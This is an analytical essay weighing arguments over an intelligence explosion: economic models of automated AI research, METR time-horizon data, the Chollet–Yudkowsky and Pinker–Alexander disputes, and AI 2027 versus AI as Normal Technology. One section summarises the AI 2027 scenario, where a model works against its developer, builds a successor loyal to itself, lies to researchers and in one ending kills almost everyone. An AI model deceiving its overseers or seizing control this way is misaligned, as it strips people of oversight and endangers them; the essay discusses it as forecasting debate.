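In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the pace of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu left open.

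### A self-sustaining loop or a lossy one?

In a paper published in September 2026, Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think years of progress could then happen in months or less. Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

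Chan and colleagues start by estimating the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, compared with only thousands employed at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current models do.

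How much 20 million researchers would achieve depends on *λ*. If research labour grew ten-thousandfold and nothing else limited progress, research would speed up about 250 times with *λ* at 0.6, but only about six times with *λ* at 0.2.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, expects heavy losses of this kind. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. He says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models produce further models, larger gains from each new model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all of these assumptions. He argues that a laboratory gets more repetition as it applies more agents and computing power to a problem. He expects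 socially destabilising change within a few years, but progress that looks "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

The third requirement is stricter than the condition for acceleration in the economic models. With *λ* = 0.6, ten times as many researchers achieve only about four times as much. Despite that loss, progress accelerates as long as *β* is below 0.6. To rule out acceleration, Lambert would have to show that the losses are large enough to push *λ* below *β*, or that they grow with the workforce. His forecast of a linear trend also depends on the scale, because steady exponential growth in efficiency is a straight line on an index that rises by a fixed amount whenever efficiency doubles.

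Lambert explained where he expects the friction in an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), which argued against a forecast called *AI 2027*. He described AI research as messy work that depends on poking around in data and following hunches. While developing a model called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics. He called this a lucky find that an automated search for higher scores would not have led to. He also thought rising benchmark scores made progress look faster than it was, because laboratories buy training data that closely resembles the tests.

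Part of that essay now looks wrong. Lambert thought laboratories were unlikely to give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of computing. But Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, though OpenAI didn't give the starting share. Lambert also doubted that training on coding problems would teach models to make discoveries, and AI has since proved theorems that experts had tried to prove for years without success. His point about data has held up better. Chan and colleagues agree that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and that progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback.

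In a comment on the Interconnects essay, a reader who expects an intelligence explosion pointed out that the forecast Lambert was attacking already assumes large losses, since it has the equivalent of about 8 million AI workers speeding up research only 25 times. The forecast also assumes that AI will match the best people at the messy parts of research as well as at coding. Lambert can reasonably doubt that assumption, but he can't reasonably say that its supporters overlooked the messy parts. A reader of the later Interconnects essay asked whether the friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck, which is the question Lambert most needs to answer.

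Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", an outcome between the two positions. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, then reducing that process's computing a hundredfold cuts the total by only about half. Progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. They consider such spurts likely because AI helps most where results are easy to check.

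### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do research is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to figures that Tadepalli takes from METR, it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days counting from 2023. In its January update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days counting from 2024, so the trend had clearly steepened. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 110 days on largely software tasks. This isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because a different choice of tasks could explain it. The January update had lowered the estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89 mainly by changing the tasks.

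A self-reinforcing loop would keep shortening the doubling time, but so far the doubling time has shortened once and then stayed roughly level. The earlier speedup also has other explanations. Tadepalli cites an estimate that attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to increased computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, links the faster pace to the growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to a tenfold increase each year.

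Time horizons also leave out part of what a researcher does. METR found in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Ord adds that the measure could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A model that never failed on tasks of this kind would have an infinite time horizon but might still learn slowly or lack originality.

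Anthropic has measured the automation of research more directly. It divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI's share of the company's approved code had already passed 80 percent by May.

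These shares measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research advances. By the bottleneck formula, doing 26 percent of the work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, and doing 80 percent instantly would make it five times as fast. A steady rise in the automated share would therefore speed up research only a little for a long time and then very sharply near the end, unless chip shortages or slow training runs became the limit. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the ones AI already does.

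Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop has crossed the threshold yet. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips, those 6.5 points would have to multiply research effort by about 2.7 as well, or roughly 15 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI made engineers barely more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is too high, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be only 9 percent a point.

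They conclude that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that software efficiency triples each year. They also list a tenfold estimate, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, so 9 percent would be enough to cross it. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point is rising. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, likewise say that the threshold has not been reached but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

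Crossing it might still improve only some abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at making AI software more efficient, a task with quick and clear results. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI could then improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge, although a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that worked for everything else too.

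## Steven Pinker against Scott Alexander: is intelligence one quantity?

The economic models mostly treat an AI's ability as a number that can rise, and Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doesn't grant that. He thinks intelligence is a collection of separate skills, so he considers a machine with vastly more of it a fantasy like Superman. In autumn 2026 he and Scott Alexander argued about this in public letters. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, had made a related case against the intelligence explosion nine years earlier.

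### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) begins with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He objected that this tradition considers the brain apart from everything around it. He asked whether a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He also noted that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck", a summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

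On this view, an AI that redesigns its own mind improves only one part of a larger system, and the other parts soon limit its progress. Chollet pointed out that self-improving systems are already common. Robots help build better robots, and empires use conquered land to conquer more. Their growth doesn't explode, because they run short of something or somebody resists them. He thought that civilization as a whole would eventually build superhuman AI, but that such an AI, like a single person, could not design something smarter than itself on its own.

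Eliezer Yudkowsky answered almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He discussed at length a theorem that Chollet had cited against general intelligence. The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a simple rule for predicting coin flips, due to Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of landing heads:

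(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After a thousand heads in a row, the rule puts the chance of another at 99.9 percent. In a universe where every sequence of flips was equally likely, the true chance would still be 50 percent, and the rule would be useless. But in the real world patterns tend to continue, so the rule works for coins with any bias. A person does better still, because they can also notice when heads and tails alternate. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the real world, which is all Yudkowsky needed to show, so the theorem doesn't help Chollet.

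The modest achievements of geniuses also show little about what a machine with a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster could do, because Einstein had neither advantage over other people. Yudkowsky's other favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, is weaker than he thought. He saw no reason why an AI couldn't teach itself science as quickly as the program had taught itself Go. But the rules of Go are a perfect simulation of the game, so a program can play millions of games inside a computer. Nobody has a comparable simulation of a living cell or an economy.

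Both men accepted that an AI would need some outside experience, but they disagreed about how much this would slow progress. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with only computers to experiment on, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, this implies that the steps that can't speed up take about 2 percent of the time today, a share neither man had measured. If they took 20 percent, progress would be only five times as fast.

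Chollet's comparison between one brain and a civilization has also become less convincing. The 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate would be closer to a civilization, so they wouldn't be limited by working alone, though shortages of chips and data could still hold them back.

### Chollet's own test

Chollet later turned his ideas about intelligence into a test. In an interview with The Verge (2019), he argued against judging AI by its performance on fixed tasks such as board games. That year he released a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games without instructions. According to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*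 (2024), Chollet argued that language models would never be truly intelligent in the usual sense, though other approaches to AI might succeed.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

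The early scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which reported that people could solve all the new games. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the later scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

These results count heavily against the 2024 claim. Chollet could reply that language models have changed, since developers now use reinforcement learning to make them reason at length before they answer. But they are still language models, so he would have to limit his claim to models without this training.

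In his 2017 essay, Chollet cited the AI of the day, which could play Go or classify images and do little else, as evidence that every intelligent system is highly specialised. A model that writes software, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games is evidence against that. But the essay's main claim was that bottlenecks would restrain a self-improving system. Puzzle scores can't test that claim, because an ARC puzzle contains everything the solver needs and a computer can mark the answer at once. Astra gained 30 points when engineers changed only the software around it, which fits Chollet's view that performance depends on surroundings as well as on the brain.

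### Better gadgets, or a faster Einstein

Pinker set out his position in June 2022 in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) records in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He predicted "just better and better gadgets", with no superintelligence, existential threat or foom.

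Aaronson admitted he couldn't define superintelligence, but thought he could describe an example. He imagined a computer simulation of Einstein's brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Together with thousands of equally fast simulations of other great scientists and artists, it would soon dominate the world's intellectual life.

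Pinker gave three answers. The first was that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s, Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker did not think that producing such advice in seconds would be superintelligent.

His second answer was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster barely helps. If each added element doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speedup lets the search cover only ten more elements in the same time. But Einstein didn't search blindly, and Aaronson pointed out that a simulated Einstein would have the same talent for shortcuts before anyone sped him up.

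Pinker's third argument, and his best, is that science depends on particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which produce data at their own pace. An Einstein who thought faster would still have had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers first measured the bending of starlight that general relativity predicts.

Pinker's point is about the speed of discovery, however. It is a reason to doubt that AI could produce centuries' worth of new physical technology in months, but a much weaker reason to doubt rapid progress in software, where experiments run on computers. It also doesn't limit what an AI could do with existing knowledge.

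The two men resumed a month later, after the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*, the general factor in human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and *g* is the statistical measure of that tendency. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among people and has nothing to do with AI. He argued that good swimmers are probably also better than average at fencing and shooting, but nobody can design a super-athlete by extrapolating pentathlon scores. He added that simple programs had beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, and that this had not helped anyone build a self-driving car.

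Pinker also clarified his claim that superintelligence is incoherent. He said people could recognise it if they saw it, just as they could recognise Superman, but that doesn't make it physically possible. Aaronson considered this a large retreat, because the question was now about physics and engineering instead of meaning. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the size of the human brain, and evolution didn't select it for algebra, so Aaronson saw no reason to think it was close to the best that physics allows. He asked whether Pinker thought machines that do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or might arrive this century and still be mere tools. AI progress can undermine only the first of these reasons for calm.

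### The letters of 2026

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever insults, and said bets should concern predictions people can verify. He praised Alexander warmly but maintained that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, beginning with the story of an AI turning human bodies into paperclips.

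Pinker then listed four arguments, the first of which Alexander (2026) quotes in full in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In it, Pinker accuses believers in doom of treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argues instead, as he did to Aaronson, that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

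In his answer, published on 6 October, Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will surpass humans. He says his argument depends on nothing more. As in his essay on S-curves, he sees no good reason to expect progress to level off just below the human level.

Alexander then defends general ability with evidence from animals. Psychologists have found something like *g* in rats. Reader, Hager and Laland found it across primate species, and Alexander says MacLean and colleagues extended something similar to birds. The bird evidence is weaker than it sounds, because MacLean's team measured self-control on two tasks. But the overall pattern is plausible, and Alexander suggests it may depend on something as basic as the number of neurons.

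Alexander's evidence from AI matters more. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. This answers Pinker's example of the 1970s programs that were good at recalling digits and nothing else, because abilities do rise together in language models.

That pattern doesn't prove that a single quantity lies behind all the abilities. Cars have become faster, safer and quieter over the past century, but nobody infers a general factor of car quality. Each new language model has usually had more computing power, data and development work, which could improve many separate skills at once. But Alexander's argument doesn't need a single quantity, because if a hundred separate abilities are all rising, each will pass the human level unless something stops it. Pinker therefore has to name an ability that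 will stay below that level and explain why. His candidate is acquiring knowledge that comes only from experiments. Alexander's main example of recent progress, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, doesn't show that AI can do this, because mathematics doesn't require experiments.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a position between the two. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that reducing this ability to one number requires arbitrary choices. The definition is close to Pinker's but adds breadth. A system could be extraordinarily capable by this standard and still make errors that few people would make. Pinker can therefore be right that intelligence is not one quantity but wrong to infer that superintelligence is impossible.

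Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Four days later, Hollis Robbins reviewed the dispute in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, Pinker considers an AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. That disagreement is about human behaviour, so a better theory of intelligence wouldn't settle it.

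### Three failed doubts

Alexander's most damaging charge is that Pinker has doubted AI progress at every stage and been wrong each time. He dates the first doubt to 2019, around the release of GPT-2.

The second comes from the debate with Aaronson. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had shown that GPT-3 failed at trivial problems, such as counting two trophies and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making these mistakes. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that even success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. People now use GPT-3's successors to answer email and draft legal briefs. Pinker had written that nobody used GPT-3 for either task, because its design had no way to represent intentions.

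Pinker's third doubt comes from a February 2023 interview about ChatGPT. The Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) reports that he was impressed by it but thought it made too many things up. Alexander quotes him as doubting that it would "improve exponentially". By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled almost five times in the twenty months to November 2026.

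Pinker hedged the 2022 forecast, and he admitted at the time that neural networks had already refuted his intuitions about them. But all three errors were in the same direction, which suggests that his theory of intelligence is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. The idea that intelligence consists of mechanisms doesn't imply that the mechanisms will stop improving, so his pessimism about progress must have come from somewhere else.

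How much this matters for extinction depends on why someone doubts that AI will cause it. Suppose a skeptic gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 5 percent chance if it does. Her estimate of the overall risk is 0.5 percent. If recent progress convinces her that superintelligence is 90 percent likely, her estimate rises to 4.5 percent, which is nine times higher but still far below Alexander's. To raise it further, he would have to argue about an AI's goals and its means of killing everyone, and Pinker's errors about arithmetic and email are not evidence about either.

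Pinker can't fully use this defence, because in 2022 he concluded that AI poses no existential threat directly from his claim that intelligence comes in many kinds. He also gave reasons that don't depend on that claim. He argued that the wish to dominate is a human trait that a tool needn't share, and that the real dangers, such as mass unemployment and deception, call for many specific remedies, as fires and drownings do. Better AI doesn't refute the first argument, but it makes the second harder to defend, since people developed fire codes by studying fires they had survived.

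### Moods with decimal points

Pinker's November letter reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker's verdict on such figures: "moods with decimal points". The economist Tim Harford was equally dismissive in October, after Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years had spread widely. Why not, asks Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, "just make up a number"? (P(doom) is slang for the probability of doom.)

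The arithmetic of the standard argument partly supports this complaint. If each of its six premises has an 80 percent probability, given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is 26 percent. At 75 percent each, it falls to 18 percent, and at 85 percent, it rises to 38 percent. Nobody can judge such premises to within five percentage points, yet changing each by that much in either direction produces results that cover more than Alexander's whole range.

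There is also no good way to check the result. Pinker observes that the probability of extinction in Alexander's figures is higher than a betting market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. Bettors who misjudge Rubio's chances will lose money and may learn from it, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Forecasters can build a record on related questions, such as how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, though success there doesn't guarantee good judgement about extinction.

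Someone who refuses to give a number but calls the risk "preposterous" is still estimating a probability, only less exactly. A government that ignores the risk is acting as if its probability were close to zero. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

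His calculation doesn't depend on whether the risk is 2 percent or 30, but it requires an estimate of how much the work would reduce that risk, which is just as hard to make. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the expected benefit would be about eight thousand lives. That could still justify a small research institute but not a worldwide halt to AI development, so the size of the reduction matters most for drastic precautions.

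## AI as Normal Technology against AI 2027: how fast would society change?

Even if AI speeds up AI research, the rest of the world might take decades to feel the effects. Two documents from April 2025 became the best-known statements of the fast and slow views. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Twelve days later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

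### Nine months from coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research, and uses each one to help build the next.

| Date | What OpenBrain has | Speed of research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, an assistant for coding and research | 1.5 times normal |
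| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best people at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | A workforce of Agent-3 copies that most human staff can no longer help | 10 times |
| August 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, running as 300,000 copies | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

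At ten times normal speed, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as people alone would in ten weeks. But AI 2027 attributes only half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so AI as a whole improves about five times as fast. AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time according to how much AI would be helping. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become nearly four years.

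In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 seems to be working against OpenBrain, and AI 2027 splits into two endings. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending a committee of executives and officials votes six to four to stop and investigate. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build new models that reason in English so that people can read the reasoning. Humans keep control, though very few of them have much say. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the "race" ending.

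The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers. Its authors explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against the scenario but would be only weak evidence against its authors' forecasts.

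### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into stages, each with its own speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The invention is the large language model, and the innovation is a product that uses it, such as an AI code editor. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps. Later, people and organisations adapt to it, perhaps until everyone has custom software. Faster AI research speeds up the first stage much more than the others.

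"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric factory as its main historical example. Power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factories gained little productivity from it until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the order of the work. That also required different skills and management, and firms learned what worked by trial and error.

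The economic gains from steam were also slow to arrive. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise total output much. If an invention doubles productivity in industries that produce 2 percent of a country's output, total output rises by 2 percent.

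The comparison with AI is imperfect because electrification needed cables, motors and often new buildings, while chatbots reached people through phones and computers they already owned. That removes much of the physical delay, but organisations still need time to adapt. A law firm can subscribe to a model in an afternoon, yet may take years to decide who checks the work, who is liable for mistakes and how to train junior lawyers.

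Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A brilliant model without access to money, laboratories or networks has little power, and people decide how much access to give it. They point out that people have become far more powerful over the centuries through better tools, while their brains have stayed much the same, and they expect AI to be another such tool. The argument is weakest on hacking, because an AI that is good at breaking into computers can use that capability to take power nobody gave it.

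Because Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in forecasts, they favour resilience, meaning preparations that help society absorb many kinds of shock, over drastic measures designed for superintelligence. They argue that if AI turns out to be normal, those measures would worsen ordinary problems such as inequality. Kokotajlo's record gives them some support. His 2021 scenario correctly predicted export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly didn't even get the direction right.

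Resilience has a limit, since a society can't recover from extinction. But some of the preparations that make a society more resilient, such as better computer security and faster detection of new diseases, would also make it harder for an AI to cause extinction.

### The cautious hospital and the impatient doctor

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns keep new methods out of important decisions for decades. Their example was a sepsis-detection tool that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the pace and that hospitals are among the most cautious. It cites a study which found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from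 19 to 79 percent in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this reply. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The two sides are measuring different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, even though her hospital still runs as before. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is true of a few high-level decisions, but most economic output comes from millions of people doing routine work, where hours do matter.

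They also disagree about how quickly AI could learn from experience. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement had to be tested safely on real roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning doesn't have to take decades, and a future AI might learn as efficiently. But however quickly the cars learned, a company would still have to prove they were safe. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles of driving, so it would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

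In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they thought it "mostly talks past us". The AI Futures Project considers recursive self-improvement the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed it, since they think an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. *AI is not normal technology*, a later LessWrong post, disputes a different step in their reasoning. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

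In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do any mental work people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon, and that it might not come this decade. Their remaining dispute was mostly about whether and when strong AGI would arrive. Both sides also held that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems.

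### What the slow side now concedes

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the slow view a year later and announced a new research organisation, STABL. It plots opinions about AI by how transformative someone thinks AI could be and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and rules take the obstacles seriously but want technology to adapt to them. Kapoor and his colleagues think too few people take both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously.

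"AI as Normal Technology" uses medicine as its example. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues go further than most skeptics and ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. If they find a way, it will weaken one of the bottlenecks their own forecast depends on.

They now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is a smaller concession than it looks, because the 2025 guide had already said that the slow forecast didn't depend on progress stalling. Their view of automated AI research has changed more. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Now they "take RSI seriously" and plan to measure progress towards it, to get early warning of its effects. Early warning would be of little use if the speed of research inside a laboratory didn't affect the danger.

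Kapoor and colleagues still doubt the usual evidence on automated research. Most tests use tasks with checkable answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. That is better evidence about original research than a coding score, but the test covered only the agents available at the time. METR reported in the same month that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

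### The scenario's record so far

Kokotajlo and Lifland assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. If that pace held throughout, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in the spring of 2029.

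Some of what AI 2027 predicted for 2026 came early or went further than predicted. It predicted that the leading company would have $35 billion of revenue for the year. The growth rates in Anthropic's November securities filing, which Fortune reported, imply that the company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months, including $17 billion in the third quarter. The American military signed large contracts with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

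The ability to do long tasks is behind AI 2027's schedule. AI 2027 suggested that in March 2027 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. METR's latest figure for public models is 27 hours, at a 50 percent success rate. If that figure keeps doubling at the current rate, it will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. The scenario's coder is an internal model, and real companies also have unreleased models that are ahead of their public ones, so the true gap is probably smaller. A delay of one or two years fits the AI 2027 authors' median forecasts quite well and gives little support to the view that the whole sequence was decades away.

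### Users, jobs and working hours

When asked in 2025 what 2027 would be like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". So far, they have mostly been right about daily life. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote, after a few weeks away from work for his wedding, that it would have been very easy not to think about AI at all. He called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and noted that it has given most people no tangible new goods.

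Adoption has nevertheless been very fast. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave the company's total as 1.2 billion in September 2026. Electricity took decades to reach a comparable share of the world's population. But a weekly user may ask for one recipe or spend forty hours writing software, so these counts can't show whether the share of working time spent using AI, which was small in 2024, has grown much.

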